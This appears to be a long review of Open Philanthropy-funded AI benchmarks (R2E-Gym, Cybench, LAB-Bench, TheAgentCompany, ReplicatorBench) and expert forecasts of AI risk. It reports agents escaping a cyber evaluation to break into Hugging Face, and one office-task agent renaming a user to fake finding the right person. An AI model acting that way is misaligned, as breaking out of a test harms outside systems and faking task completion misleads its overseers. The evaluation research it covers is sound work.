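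Open Philanthropy helped pay for a project that made an AI agent more capable. In August 2024 it funded Koushik Sen's team at Berkeley to develop a software engineering benchmark with a framework called Repository2Environment, or R2E, as Good Ventures records. The following April, Jain, Singh and colleagues (2025), in *R2E-Gym*, released more than 8,100 programming tasks intended mainly for training. Sen and his co-authors credit an Open Philanthropy grant for R2E. They trained an open model on 3,321 successful attempts by Claude 3.5 Sonnet, which raised its score on SWE-bench Verified, a checked set of 500 SWE-bench problems, from 7.0% to 34.4%. It is unclear how much of the grant went into this work, but R2E-Gym looks a lot like a project whose main aim was a better agent, which the call excluded.

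A second case has a looser link to Open Philanthropy. In *SWE-smith*, Yang, Lieret and colleagues (2025) planted bugs in 128 existing programs to make 50,000 training tasks. They say they released everything "to catalyze the development of stronger open-source LM agents". Four of the ten authors had helped create SWE-bench. Yang and colleagues thank Open Philanthropy and the investment firm Andreessen Horowitz for funding, but don't name a grant. They also thank Narasimhan for discussions, but he is not an author, so the disputed Princeton grant may or may not have contributed.

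Neubig co-authored SWE-Gym, a set of 2,438 programming tasks from December 2024 and one of the first open training environments of this kind. Nothing links it to his Open Philanthropy grant, but it supports defun's point that Open Philanthropy was funding people who also make agents better.

By 2026 the practice was common. *SWE-TRACE* (2026) calls the shift from evaluation-only benchmarks to training environments a major recent trend, and gives SWE-Gym and SWE-smith as examples. Some researchers have left Epoch AI, another of the funder's grantees, for a company that builds such environments. *Immersion in the GitHub Universe* (2026) reports that training on a newer collection of tasks raised an open model's score on SWE-bench Verified from 22.0% to 64.0%. Habryka's forecast about training has held up better than Christiano's, since these gains are far from marginal. Christiano was right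 that written reasoning would remain useful, at least in these systems. Jain and colleagues' model scored 34.4% after learning from the stronger agent's written thoughts and actions, compared with 30.4% after learning from the actions alone.

It is less clear that Open Philanthropy's money made the most advanced AI arrive sooner. R2E-Gym and SWE-smith both used commercial models to teach their own, which remained weaker. Yang and colleagues' best model scored 40.2%, while Claude 3.7 Sonnet scored 58.2% with the same agent program. Both teams also left the programs used in SWE-bench out of their training data, so their models had not simply learned the test answers. Others were doing similar work. SWE-bench came with about 19,000 training examples when it appeared, a month before Open Philanthropy opened its call, and *Immersion in the GitHub Universe* found SWE-smith's tasks slightly less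 useful for training than SWE-Gym's, despite being far more numerous.

The leading companies rarely disclose what they train on, so they may have used these tools more than outsiders can see. On the public evidence, the grants probably helped open models catch up a little faster and made little difference to the best models. This harm is smaller than Cotra was prepared to accept, but it came from a kind of project her rules were meant to exclude.

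Habryka's spending limit would not have prevented it. The Berkeley grant was below $1 million, and Yang and colleagues made their 50,000 tasks for $1,360, or less than 3 cents each, and about 20 hours of one person's time. A funder who wanted to limit acceleration would do better to ask whether outsiders could use the finished product to train a model, and to decide before paying which parts the grantee will release.

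### When the test itself does harm

The survey covered how measurement affects the speed of AI progress, but not what could go wrong during a test. In her draft, Cotra invited work on phishing, ransomware and finding unknown flaws in real software. She acknowledged in a footnote that studying overtly dangerous abilities raised more ethical and practical problems than other research, but she thought researchers could manage them.

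This was easy to believe in 2023. In one early test, researchers told an agent built on GPT-4 to trick a volunteer into giving up a password. The agent looked the volunteer up online and wrote a reasonable email, but its fake login page was unconvincing. The test put nobody at much risk, because the agent was weak and the target had agreed to take part.

A stronger agent changes this, and so does the funder's preference for realism. Testers learn most about hacking ability from an agent that does not refuse, in a setting close to the real internet. An agent can also do the most damage under those conditions if it leaves the test, as OpenAI's agents did when they broke into Hugging Face during a cyber evaluation in July 2026. Testers can cut the agent off from the internet and give it a simulated network to attack, but then they have to make the simulation realistic enough for the result to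 be meaningful and ensure that the agent cannot escape it.

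## Cybench and LAB-Bench: funded benchmarks used to test models before release

Cybench, built by a Stanford team led by Percy Liang, tests whether AI agents can break into computer systems. LAB-Bench, built by FutureHouse, a non-profit that develops AI scientists, tests how well models handle the everyday problems of biology research. Open Philanthropy funded both through its 2023 call. In its 2025 call for better evaluations, *Request for Proposals*, it gave them as examples of benchmarks that government testers had already used on new models before release.

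### Hacking contests as an exam

In capture the flag, a type of computer security contest, the organisers hide a secret string of text, called the flag, in a deliberately flawed program or website. Teams must find the flaw and use it to reach the flag. The string is hard to guess, so a computer can mark the task by comparing the answer with the flag.

*Cybench* (Zhang, Perry and colleagues, 2024) contains 40 tasks from four professional-level competitions: HackTheBox, SekaiCTF, Glacier and HKCert. The tasks cover six areas, including cryptography, web security and digital forensics. The agent works on a computer with standard security tools installed.

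Zhang and colleagues rated each task's difficulty by its first solve time, the time the first human team took to solve it during the competition. Some competitions instead assign points in advance, which is a matter of opinion. First solve times range from 2 minutes to 24 hours and 54 minutes, with a median of about 52 minutes. The measure is rough because the clock keeps running while teams work on other tasks, which can overstate the effort involved. But it also records the fastest team in the contest, and a typical professional would take longer.

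Most of the tasks were too hard for the agents of 2024, so the team also broke them down into smaller questions, or subtasks. In one task, a website has a flawed login system. The agent answers four questions about the flaws and then a fifth, whose answer is the flag. GPT-4o scored 4/5 and got the flag right. An agent moves on to the next question even if it got the previous one wrong, so it can still earn marks after an early mistake.

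Zhang and colleagues tested eight models, giving each one attempt per task. An agent working without subtasks could take at most 15 steps.

| Model | Whole tasks solved without subtasks | Average subtask score |
|---|---|---|
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 17.5% | 43.9% |
| GPT-4o | 12.5% | 28.7% |
| Claude 3 Opus | 10.0% | 36.8% |
| o1-preview | 10.0% | 46.8% |
| Llama 3.1 405B | 7.5% | 20.5% |
| Mixtral 8x22B | 7.5% | 15.2% |
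| Gemini 1.5 Pro | 7.5% | 11.7% |
| Llama 3 70B | 5.0% | 8.2% |

Each task is worth 2.5 percentage points, so Claude 3.5 Sonnet's lead over GPT-4o in the first column comes from two tasks. First solve time predicted difficulty for agents well. Without subtasks, at least one model solved 8 of the 11 tasks that the fastest human team had finished within 11 minutes, and no model solved any of the other 29.

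The team released its code and tasks, although it acknowledged that this might speed up the development of stronger hacking agents. It argued that similar tools were already public, that defenders could use such agents to find flaws in their own systems, and that governments needed evidence to regulate sensibly.

It is hard to say how much of the work on Cybench depended on Open Philanthropy's funding. Zhang and colleagues thank Open Philanthropy for its support, but Good Ventures dates the $2.9 million Stanford grant to July 2024 and the paper first appeared that August, so much of the work was probably under way before the award.

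### Questions from the biology laboratory

LAB-Bench has a different format. Its public version consists of 1,967 multiple-choice questions in eight categories. Most public biology benchmarks tested textbook knowledge, on which models were already close to experts. FutureHouse wanted to test the practical work of research. Five of the categories matter most here, because US government testers later used them:

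- SeqQA has 600 questions on reading and manipulating DNA and protein sequences.
- TableQA has 244 questions on tables from biology papers.
- FigQA has 181 questions on figures from biology papers.
- ProtocolQA has 108 questions on laboratory procedures, including how to fix one that has gone wrong.
- CloningScenarios has 33 questions on multi-step plans for copying and combining pieces of DNA.

The other three categories cover looking things up in databases, papers and their supplementary files.

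FutureHouse also had PhD-level biologists answer the questions, so that a model's score could be compared with an expert's. The biologists could use outside software on the sequence and cloning questions, and they could decline to answer if they thought they had too little information. Their scores are therefore not directly comparable with those of a model that has to answer every question from memory.

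### Testing Claude 3.5 Sonnet and o1

The US and UK governments each set up an AI Safety Institute (US AISI and UK AISI) to test advanced models. The institutes published joint reports on Anthropic's upgraded Claude 3.5 Sonnet in November 2024 (US AISI and UK AISI, 2024) and on OpenAI's o1 in December (US AISI and UK AISI, 2024). They had access to each model for a limited period before release and shared their first findings with the developer. The Claude report came out four weeks after the model.

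The published results on Cybench and LAB-Bench come from US AISI alone. UK AISI used its own set of 47 hacking tasks, 32 of them private, and did not publish its biology findings. Claude did slightly worse on the private tasks than on the 15 public ones. It may have memorised some of the public tasks, but the sample was too small to tell.

On Cybench, US AISI gave each model ten attempts at every task and up to 100 steps per attempt. It reported both the average success rate per attempt and the share of tasks that the model solved at least once, known as pass@10. Pass@10 can be much higher than the average. A model with a 20% chance of solving a task on each independent attempt has an 89% chance (1 − 0.8¹⁰) of solving it at least once in ten. Pass@10 is a reasonable measure for hacking, because an attacker who can tell whether an attempt has worked can keep trying.

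The upgraded Claude solved 32.5% of the tasks at least once, compared with 35% for the best of the older models, and US AISI attributed the difference to measurement error. The following month, o1 solved 45%, compared with 35% for the best of the other models. It solved every task that the others had solved, plus three cryptography tasks that they had not. Because there were only 40 tasks, the standard error on o1's score was 8 percentage points.

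Scores depended heavily on elicitation. Zhang and colleagues had measured o1-preview at 10.0%, but US AISI got 25.8% per attempt from the same model on the same tasks. US AISI had allowed more steps, used a different agent program and fixed bugs in some of the tasks. It found that cutting the limit to 15 steps lowered every model's score significantly, while cutting it from 100 to 50 barely affected Claude's.

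In the Stanford results, o1-preview solved fewer whole tasks than GPT-4o but scored far higher on subtasks. Under US AISI's more generous conditions, it overtook GPT-4o, which solved 19.0% per attempt. The subtask scores may have been an early sign of this, which is what partial credit is meant to provide. However, the comparison covers only one pair of models, and the gap is about the size of the standard error.

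On LAB-Bench, US AISI tried to make the comparison with humans fairer. It gave the models biology software for the sequence and cloning questions and required them to answer every question. When a biologist had skipped a question, US AISI added the score expected from guessing. A biologist who got 70 of 100 four-option questions right and skipped 20 would score 75%.

| Category | Upgraded Claude 3.5 Sonnet compared with experts | o1 compared with experts |
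|---|---|---|
| SeqQA | Slightly better | Somewhat worse |
| TableQA | Similar | Similar |
| FigQA | Worse | Worse |
| ProtocolQA | Worse | Worse |
| CloningScenarios | Worse | Worse, but similar when taking its most common answer over 20 attempts |

US AISI also checked whether models were reaching correct answers by ruling out wrong options. It rewrote 200 of the sequence questions, in five groups of 40, so that the models had to produce the answer themselves. Scores fell in four of the five groups. Many of o1's wrong answers were off by one, such as 380 instead of 379, so the model often had roughly the right method but needed the list of options to find the exact number.

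Neither report concluded that its model was safe or dangerous, and both state that the results should not be read as a judgement on whether a model is fit for release. US AISI was still unsure what o1's biology scores meant for real-world risk, and thought that experiments with people in laboratories would be more informative. The benchmarks helped officials compare new models with older ones and with experts, which is useful but far from enough to decide whether to release a model.

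### How long they lasted

Zhang and colleagues planned to keep Cybench relevant for years, partly by adding new tasks. The original 40 tasks stayed relevant for about 18 months. Anthropic began using Cybench in February 2025 with Claude 3.7 Sonnet, according to the company's history of its cyber tests. The later scores below come from *Section 3*, a set of online notes on Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Mythos Preview. A system card is a developer's report on how it tested a model.

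| Model | Released | Who ran the test | Average success per attempt |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | June 2024 | Stanford | 17.5% |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet, upgraded | October 2024 | US AISI | 26.5% |
| o1 | December 2024 | US AISI | 34.5% |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | November 2025 | Anthropic | 89% |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | February 2026 | Anthropic | 100% |
| Claude Mythos Preview | April 2026 | Anthropic | 100% |

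The three testers used different agent programs, so part of the rise comes from better elicitation. Anthropic also ran only 35 of the 40 tasks on Mythos Preview because of technical constraints. If the model had failed the other five, its score would have been 87.5%.

Memorisation may also explain some of the gain. The Stanford team chose recent tasks, nearly half of which were published after the training cutoffs of all but one of the models it tested, but models trained later could have seen the tasks and published solutions. Memorisation is unlikely to explain most of the gain, though, because UK AISI also saw rapid progress on its own tests. Its *Frontier AI Trends Report* found that models had progressed from apprentice-level hacking tasks in 2023 to some expert-level ones in 2025.

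Anthropic's scores also don't show that every developer had reached the ceiling. LLM Stats' public leaderboard, *CyBench*, lists a score of 39% for Grok 4.1 Thinking, which xAI released in the same month as Opus 4.5. Either Cybench could still distinguish between the two companies' models in late 2025, or xAI put less effort than Anthropic into eliciting its model's best performance.

Cybench, though, had stopped being useful to Anthropic. The company wrote in its Opus 4.6 system card that it could no longer use current cyber benchmarks to track progress, according to *When the Evaluator Becomes the Evaluated*, an essay on LessWrong. The essay adds that Anthropic's safety policy set no formal threshold for cyber capabilities, so even a perfect score did not commit the company to any particular precaution.

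In early 2025, Open Philanthropy had a weaker case that LAB-Bench was close to saturation. Its evidence was that Claude had matched or beaten experts in two of the five categories. Claude did worse than experts in the other three, and o1 had matched experts in only one under the main test conditions. Matching experts also does not mean a benchmark is saturated, because models can score above expert level.

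Other biology tests suggest that the funder was right to worry about the pace. Anthropic's *Strategic warning for AI risk* describes how Claude went from scoring below virologists to scoring comfortably above them within a year on a test of laboratory troubleshooting. AISI found that models could outperform PhD-level experts at writing laboratory procedures and answering open-ended questions, which have no options to eliminate.

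### What testers use now

Newer cyber tests use real software or simulate whole networks. CyberGym has 1,507 tasks that require an agent to reproduce known flaws in real open-source programs. Claude Opus 4.6 scored 66% on CyberGym when it could already solve nearly all of Cybench. Anthropic has since added tests such as ExploitBench and ExploitGym. In September 2026, it reported that Claude Mythos 5.1 substantially outperformed Claude Opus 5 on both, so these tests could still distinguish between its strongest models.

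UK AISI, now called the AI Security Institute, moved to cyber ranges, which are simulated networks that an agent must work through in many steps. Finding one flaw is usually only an early step on a range, but it would nearly complete many Cybench tasks. In *Our evaluation of Claude Mythos Preview's cyber capabilities*, AISI found that the model had improved on capture-the-flag tasks but made its most significant gains on cyber ranges.

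The ranges may not stay useful as tests much longer than Cybench did. The Decoder's *New Claude Mythos becomes the first AI model to clear all cyberattack* reports that a newer version of Mythos has since become the first model to complete all of AISI's simulated attacks. AISI also tracks the length of the cyber tasks that models can complete 80% of the time. In November 2025 it estimated that this length doubled about every eight months. By February 2026 it had cut the estimate to 4.7 months, and Mythos Preview and GPT-5.5 then exceeded that trend.

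Private companies have also begun to build harder tests. Axios' *AI's hacking skills are outgrowing existing tests* (2026) describes one from Irregular, a testing lab that works with OpenAI and Anthropic, and others from Wiz and Vals AI. The article quotes a warning in Stanford's 2026 AI Index that "evaluations intended to be challenging for years are saturated in months."

### Against the funder's criteria

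Cybench came closest to what Open Philanthropy had asked for on the third criterion, a continuous scale. Its tasks take from a few minutes to a day, its subtasks give partial credit, and scores rose over several generations of models. US AISI did not use the subtasks, but it could still see progress between models released a few months apart because the tasks varied so much in difficulty.

Cybench's tasks are also fairly consequential by the call's working rule, which looks for tasks that take an expert a few hours. The fastest human team needed at least two hours for 12 of the 40 tasks. Open Philanthropy later wrote that the hardest tasks took humans days, which somewhat overstates the time needed, since only one took the fastest team more than eight hours.

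Cybench has weaker construct validity as a measure of the ability to carry out real attacks. Some of its tasks use flaws from real software, but contestants know that a flaw exists and that someone has confirmed it can be exploited, whereas real attackers start without that knowledge and also have to avoid detection. Zhang and colleagues acknowledged that a contest task usually tests one skill, while real attacks can combine several.

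LAB-Bench fits the call less well. Open Philanthropy had ruled out ordinary question-and-answer tests, yet its largest grant helped produce a benchmark made up entirely of multiple-choice questions. The questions are much closer to research work than textbook questions are, and some are hard to answer without software. But biologists don't choose between four answers in their work, and US AISI's rewritten questions showed that the options affected the results. A model that could read tables as well as a biologist would also change few sceptics' minds about AI.

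In a footnote to its 2025 call, Open Philanthropy acknowledged that Cybench measures a precursor of catastrophic hacking ability but does not directly test, for example, whether an agent can find the most valuable kind of unknown flaw in real software. LAB-Bench measures skills such as designing procedures and reading figures, but not whether a model can help someone carry out a biology project from start to finish.

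A precursor test is most useful when models do badly. If an attack requires a certain skill and a model lacks it, the model probably can't carry out the attack alone. A high score is much harder to interpret, because the attack may require other skills that nobody has tested. Cybench could offer some reassurance in 2024, but by 2026 a perfect score didn't show how dangerous a model was.

Benchmark scores leave much room for disagreement about how dangerous a model is, as the argument over Mythos Preview shows. Anthropic considered the model so dangerous that it launched an initiative worth more than $100 million to secure critical software. Epoch AI's *Are Mythos' cyber capabilities overhyped?* (2026) recounts sceptics' reply that GPT-5.5 did about as well on a range of cyber benchmarks. Both sides could accept the same scores, much as worried and unworried forecasters had agreed about MMLU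 in 2022.

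## TheAgentCompany and other benchmarks of office, software and research work

In TheAgentCompany, a benchmark from Carnegie Mellon University, an AI agent works as an employee of an imaginary software start-up. The paper's subtitle, "Benchmarking LLM Agents on Consequential Real World Tasks", is almost word for word the title of Open Philanthropy's 2023 call. Xu, Song and colleagues (2024) acknowledge a grant from Open Philanthropy, and the last author, Graham Neubig, led the project that received Carnegie Mellon's grant. The benchmark covers ordinary office work, which Open Philanthropy had put at the top of the list in its call but then spent little on, whereas Cybench and LAB-Bench test specialist skills.

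### The company and its staff

The agent has a computer with a web browser, a code editor and a command line. It can also use four internal websites: GitLab for code, ownCloud for documents, Plane for project management and RocketChat for messages. Testers run all of this on their own machines and reset it between tasks, so different groups can test under the same conditions.

Claude 3.5 Sonnet plays the company's 17 other employees, each of whom has a name, a role and responsibilities. In one task the agent has to message two colleagues to arrange a meeting between them. Emily is free on Wednesday and Thursday and Liu only on Thursday, so the agent has to settle on Thursday.

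Xu and colleagues chose the jobs from a US Department of Labor database of occupations. They multiplied the number of people in each occupation by its median salary to find the most valuable ones, and dropped those that need a lot of physical work, such as nursing. A software company employs people in several of the remaining occupations. Twenty people spent about 3,000 hours building 175 tasks, which take a person between 10 minutes and several hours to complete.

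In a finance task, the agent fills in part of an American tax form using the company's accounts and wage records. It earns five points for answering all 16 questions correctly and three for asking the finance director about the two ambiguous ones.

Xu and colleagues wrote the tasks largely from their own experience of such jobs, and they acknowledge that real tasks may differ. Mühlbacher, Bosse and Phillips (2024) had taken the tasks in *Towards a Realistic Long-Term Benchmark for Open-Web Research Agents* from their customers' work in finance and consulting, but they had only eight. Agents built on Claude 3.5 Sonnet clearly beat those built on GPT-4o in both benchmarks, which suggests that the invented tasks measure skills more general than those needed at one imaginary company.

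### How the scoring works

Each task has several checkpoints, and each checkpoint is worth a number of points. A program usually checks them by looking at files, websites or messages, though 51 tasks also use an LLM as a judge. The score for a task is:

score = 0.5 × (points earned ÷ points available) + 0.5 × *C*

*C* is 1 if the agent passes every checkpoint and 0 otherwise.

In one project management task, the agent moves unfinished work into the next planning period (2 points out of 2) and tells the people responsible (1 out of 1). It downloads the project's code but fails to run a script on it (1 out of 2). It never shares the summary report (0 out of 2) or revises it after feedback from a manager (0 out of 1). It earns 4 of the 8 points, so it scores 0.5 × 4/8 + 0.5 × 0, or 25%. It would score 44% with 7 points and 100% with all 8.

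This is a sensible compromise between the two kinds of scoring in the accounting example, because partial work counts for something but a finished job counts for far more. The scores also show how far agents got before they failed. Gemini 2.5 Pro completed 30.3% of the tasks and had an average score of 39.3%. The extra 9 percentage points came from the 69.7% of tasks it didn't complete. It averaged about 13% on those, which means it earned about a quarter of the points available on them, so most of its failures were probably not near misses.

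### Better at programming than at paperwork

In the first results, from December 2024, Claude 3.5 Sonnet did best, completing 24.0% of the tasks. Xu and colleagues added newer models in 2025, and Gemini 2.5 Pro then did best, at an average cost of about $4 per task. It also ran in a newer version of the agent program, which may explain some of the improvement.

| Kind of work | Tasks | Completed by Claude 3.5 Sonnet | Completed by Gemini 2.5 Pro |
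|---|---|---|---|
| Software engineering | 69 | 21 | 26 |
| Human resources | 29 | 7 | 10 |
| Project management | 28 | 10 | 11 |
| Administration | 15 | 0 | 2 |
| Data science | 14 | 2 | 2 |
| Finance | 12 | 1 | 1 |
| Other | 8 | 1 | 1 |
| Total | 175 | 42 | 53 |

Gemini completed 38% of the software tasks but only 11% of those in administration and finance, many of which would seem easier to a person. Xu and colleagues suspect that this is because developers concentrate on coding and can train on huge amounts of public code, while companies keep their paperwork private.

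Some of the low scores for office work may reflect trouble with one piece of software, ownCloud, which would weaken the benchmark's construct validity. The agent often got stuck on ownCloud's welcome message because it could not click the "x" to close it. Gemini completed 13% of the 70 tasks that used ownCloud, compared with 41% of those that used Plane.

Other failures do look like failures at the job. One agent could not find the person it was supposed to question, so it renamed another user to match. Another asked a colleague, Alex, whom to meet next and was told to introduce itself to Chen Xinyi, but it stopped there, as if the task were done. The simulated staff can also make mistakes. Alex described Chen as a member of the frontend team, but the company's staff list gives her job as human resources manager. Xu and colleagues checked the 41 tasks that involved simulated staff at the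 time and found a problem in only one run.

Xu and colleagues mostly tested the models in OpenHands, an agent made by the company Neubig co-founded. OpenHands completed 8.6% of the tasks with GPT-4o, while a rival agent that used GPT-4o and another OpenAI model completed 4.0%. Others can check this comparison because the code is public, but it was also good publicity for OpenHands.

TheAgentCompany has no human scores to compare with the agents'. People tested every task to make sure it was possible, but Xu and colleagues could not afford to recruit enough professionals to measure how well or how quickly they would do the tasks. Readers therefore can't tell whether a score of 30% is far below what a competent new employee would get or only moderately below.

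Recent scores are hard to find. AnotherWrapper's *The Agent Company* (2026), a website that collects results from elsewhere, puts DeepSeek-V3.2-Exp first with 52.4%, followed by Claude Sonnet 4 and Claude 3.7 Sonnet. It is unclear whether the 52.4% counts only completed tasks or includes partial credit. All three models date from 2025, so leading developers may have stopped reporting results on this benchmark well before it was saturated. *TheMCPCompany* (2025) adapted the benchmark's imaginary company to test agents that have a large set of purpose-made tools.

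### Replicating research

The Center for Open Science, a non-profit that promotes transparent research, received $1.7 million to test whether LLMs can evaluate, replicate and conduct research. Wu (2024), one of the investigators, wrote in the post *Benchmark* that the team would test whether a model could read a paper and predict if its main findings would hold up in an independent study.

The first benchmark from the project, *ReplicatorBench* (Nguyen, Obadage and colleagues, 2026), covers replication, which means testing a published claim on new data. It uses 39 studies from the social and behavioural sciences that human teams had already tried to replicate, succeeding with 20 and failing with 19. The agent looks for new data, writes a plan, runs the analysis and decides whether the claim holds up. Nguyen and colleagues name the 2023 call in their acknowledgements.

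GPT-5 reached the same conclusion as the human team for 30 of the 39 studies, or 77%. OpenAI's o3 did so for 26, GPT-4o for 24 and GPT-5-mini for 19. Predicting that every claim would replicate would have matched the human team on 20.

However, GPT-5 could not have replicated 77% of the studies without help. The agents had to search for data, but whatever they found, Nguyen and colleagues then gave them the correct data and human-written code for the analysis. When GPT-5 had to write its own code, it agreed with the human teams less often. It also found all the data it needed for only three of the 19 studies whose data was available online.

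The partial scores are less reliable than the final verdicts because an LLM awards them. The GPT-4o agent scored 82 out of 100 for interpreting results when GPT-4o was the judge, but 53 when GPT-5 judged the same work. GPT-4o agreed better with human judges overall, so the lower score isn't necessarily the right one. An agent can also appear to do well while making a serious mistake. One agent fixed a crash by loading the wrong file, which had a similar name to the right one, and the program then ran without crashing but gave the wrong answer.

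In June 2026, the Center for Open Science announced in *Benchmarking LLM Agents on Scientific Tasks* (2026) that Princeton's Holistic Agent Leaderboard, which tests agents under standard conditions, had accepted ReplicatorBench. Nguyen and colleagues had tested only OpenAI models, the newest from August 2025, so this should help keep the results up to date.

Of the three abilities that Open Philanthropy paid to test, only replication has a finished benchmark, and the rest of the project is behind the original plan. In October 2026, the project's page, *Benchmarking LLM Agents on Scientific Tasks*, still listed the benchmarks for reviewing papers and making discoveries as future work. Penn State's part of the project was due to end on 1 July, according to Penn State College of IST's *Benchmark*. The team is working on a test of whether agents make consistent, justified and transparent choices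 when there are several reasonable ways to analyse the same data. The Center for Open Science had also promised, in *From Open Science to AI*, to compare models with experts who would judge papers without knowing which ones other researchers were re-testing, but ReplicatorBench does not include that comparison.

### The Cambridge and Princeton grants

The Cambridge grant was for a benchmark of data science, the work of collecting and analysing data to help people make decisions. So far its leaders have published a survey of other people's benchmarks, *Measuring Data Science Automation* (Testini, Hernández-Orallo and Pacchiardi, 2025). It found that most benchmarks test well-defined jobs, such as cleaning a dataset or building a model to predict a given quantity. Few test whether an AI system can work out what a client needs or decide which data to collect. Most also give the AI either a single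 step or the whole job, although people often work with AI in ways that fall in between.

Testini and Pacchiardi acknowledge Open Philanthropy's funding without naming the grant, but Pacchiardi and Hernández-Orallo were two of the three people leading the funded project. The benchmark may still be in development, as a June 2026 CHIA staff profile, *Irene Testini*, described her as working on benchmarks of AI agents for data science.

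*DSAgentBench* (2026) has 275 data science tasks that require agents to use several programs on a real computer. The best of the 15 models tested, Claude Sonnet 4.6, completed 56.7%, and every open model completed less than 1%. TheAgentCompany has 14 data science tasks, too few to measure such differences with much precision.

The $1 million Princeton grant for software engineering is the hardest to connect to specific results. SWE-bench came out before Open Philanthropy opened its call for proposals, and SWE-smith has only a loose link to the award.

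### What other benchmarks of paid work offer

In September 2025, OpenAI released GDPval, a benchmark of tasks from 44 occupations. Experienced professionals compare the AI's work with a human expert's without knowing which is which. At launch, they judged the best model's work to be as good as or better than the expert's in almost half of the comparisons.

A month later, the data company Scale AI and the non-profit Center for AI Safety released the Remote Labor Index. It consists of projects that clients had paid freelancers to do, and the best agent at launch did acceptable work on 2.5% of them.

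These results are so far apart partly because the designers divided up the work differently. GDPval gives the model the files it needs and asks for one piece of work, such as a report. The Remote Labor Index asks for a complete project that a client would accept. Both scores are a year old, but they show that "AI can do half the work" means little unless the speaker also defines a unit of work.

Both benchmarks include a comparison with professionals, which TheAgentCompany lacks, and neither came out of the 2023 call. This suggests that others would have tried to measure paid work without Open Philanthropy's money. But TheAgentCompany appeared nine months before GDPval and, unlike GDPval, tests whether an agent can ask colleagues for information and navigate a company's systems. Anyone can also run it without hiring professionals to grade the results. Independent tests are also arguably worth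 funding when the main alternative comes from a company that sells the models.

A newer benchmark of professional work, Snorkel AI's *Agents' Last Exam v1.1*, has 122 public tasks across 55 sub-industries. Google's Gemini 4 Carbon leads with a pass rate of 45.9% and a score of 77.4%. The five best pass rates differ by about 4 percentage points, or five tasks, which is too little to show which model is best. Gemini's score is much higher than its pass rate, which suggests that agents now complete much of the work on tasks they still fail.

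### From scores to economic effects

Xu and colleagues warn against using their benchmark to predict whether a job will disappear, because it covers only some of each occupation's tasks. Even for the kinds of task it covers, a high score may not lead to much more output.

Software engineering, where agents do comparatively well, shows why. If writing code takes half the time needed to produce a new release of a program, and AI makes that part three times as fast, the whole job becomes 1/(0.5 + 0.5/3) = 1.5 times as fast. Even if AI wrote the code instantly, the job would only become twice as fast, because people would still have to decide what to build and check that it works; the extra releases also wouldn't create more users.

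Benchmark scores can also understate AI's effect on work. Testini and colleagues repeat an observation that electric lighting replaced lamplighters without anyone building robots to climb lampposts. Similarly, AI could score poorly on a benchmark based on how people do a job today, shortly before companies reorganise the job around AI. They recommend field studies that compare benchmark results with what happens when people use AI at work. Without such studies, it is hard to tell whether a score of 50% will precede a large effect on employment or almost none.

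So the call has largely not achieved its aim of bringing sceptics and believers closer together. Xu and colleagues started from much the same dispute as Cotra and blamed it partly on a lack of objective benchmarks, but both sides can cite their result. Believers can point out that agents went from doing almost no useful office work to completing 30% of the tasks within a few years, and sceptics can reply that the agents failed the other 70% in a simplified company.

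The call required only a set of tasks and the results of at least one agent. It might have done more to settle the argument if both camps had also been asked to predict scores before the tests and to say which results would change their minds.

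## Expert forecasts of AI: from a 2022 tournament to a standing panel

Open Philanthropy had offered to fund predictions of roughly this kind. Alongside its November 2023 call for benchmarks, it opened a second call for research on how systems built from LLMs would affect the world over the next few years. Suitable projects included expert forecasts, and Open Philanthropy especially wanted conditional ones, in which people predict what will happen if AI reaches a certain score on a benchmark. For example, two economists might each estimate how many bookkeepers Britain will employ in 2030 if an agent completes 90% of TheAgentCompany's tasks by 2028. If one expects 10% fewer than today and the other expects 70% fewer, they disagree about how companies will use AI, which a benchmark score can't resolve.

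### The call on real-world impacts

Most of the projects Open Philanthropy suggested involved finding out what people were doing with LLMs. Researchers could poll a random sample of the public, interview people who install agents in companies, or collect thousands of users' stories from sites such as Reddit. They could also gather figures on AI revenue and chip production in one place, or build games in which players guess what a model can do and then find out. The list also included randomised trials of AI's effect on productivity and a regularly updated overview of all the evidence.

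Open Philanthropy warned applicants that it would be more likely to reject these proposals than benchmark proposals, and might take longer over the ones it funded, because it expected them to vary more in how well they served its aims. It closed the call on 3 May 2024 after giving $2 million, compared with $25 million for benchmarks. Part of the $2 million funded a panel of experts to forecast AI's capabilities and economic effects.

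The small total understates Open Philanthropy's interest in forecasts, because most of its funding for them came through a separate programme. The main recipient was the Forecasting Research Institute (FRI), a non-profit that Philip Tetlock co-founded. In the call, Open Philanthropy gave FRI's 2022 tournament as an example of the forecasting competitions it had in mind.

### How the tournament worked

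In the Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament, which ran from June to October 2022, 89 superforecasters and 80 experts answered questions about AI, nuclear war, biological threats and climate change. Some questions covered the next two years, and others ran to 2030, 2050 or 2100. Over four stages, participants made forecasts, discussed them in teams and revised them. They also wrote down their reasons, and FRI gave prizes for good explanations. According to Astral Codex Ten's *The Extinction Tournament*, the hope was that the experts' knowledge and the superforecasters' skill at prediction would lead them to similar answers.

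For short-term questions, FRI could wait for the outcome and score the forecasts. The squared-error rule from Tetlock's earlier tournaments, known as the Brier score, gives forecasters a reason to be honest. If someone believes an event has probability *p* but reports *q*, they should expect a score of:

*p*(1 − *q*)² + (1 − *p*)*q*² = *p*(1 − *p*) + (*q* − *p*)²

The first term on the right does not depend on what they report. The second is zero when *q* equals *p*, so they get the best expected score by saying what they really think.

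Rewarding forecasters for accuracy does not work for a question about 2100, since they would have to wait 78 years for a prize. For every question that ran beyond 2030, FRI used reciprocal scoring. Participants gave their own forecast and also predicted what the other experts and superforecasters would say, and the best predictions of the others earned the highest scores. The idea is that someone who understands other people's reasoning well may also be a better judge of the question. There is some evidence that good reciprocal scorers are more accurate on short-term questions, but nobody knows whether this holds over decades.

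### The estimates of AI risk

Hadshar, who wrote up the AI results with FRI, gives the median forecasts of the superforecasters and of the roughly 30 AI experts.

| Outcome | Group | By 2030 | By 2050 | By 2100 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AI kills more than 10% of people within five years | Superforecasters | 0.01% | 0.73% | 2.13% |
| | AI experts | 0.35% | 5% | 12% |
| AI reduces the population below 5,000 | Superforecasters | 0.0001% | 0.03% | 0.38% |
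| | AI experts | 0.02% | 1.1% | 3% |

Of all the risks, the two groups disagreed most about AI and least about nuclear war, and months of argument hardly changed this. The Forecasting Research Institute's *Announcing "Forecasting Existential Risks"* reports that few people changed their minds, even among the most active participants and even though they were offered money for persuading others.

The superforecasters took the risk from AI seriously. They thought nuclear weapons were about twice as likely as AI to kill a tenth of humanity by 2100, but that AI was five times as likely as nuclear weapons to cause extinction. When FRI asked how they would spend an extra $10,000 on reducing such risks, both groups gave the largest share to AI.

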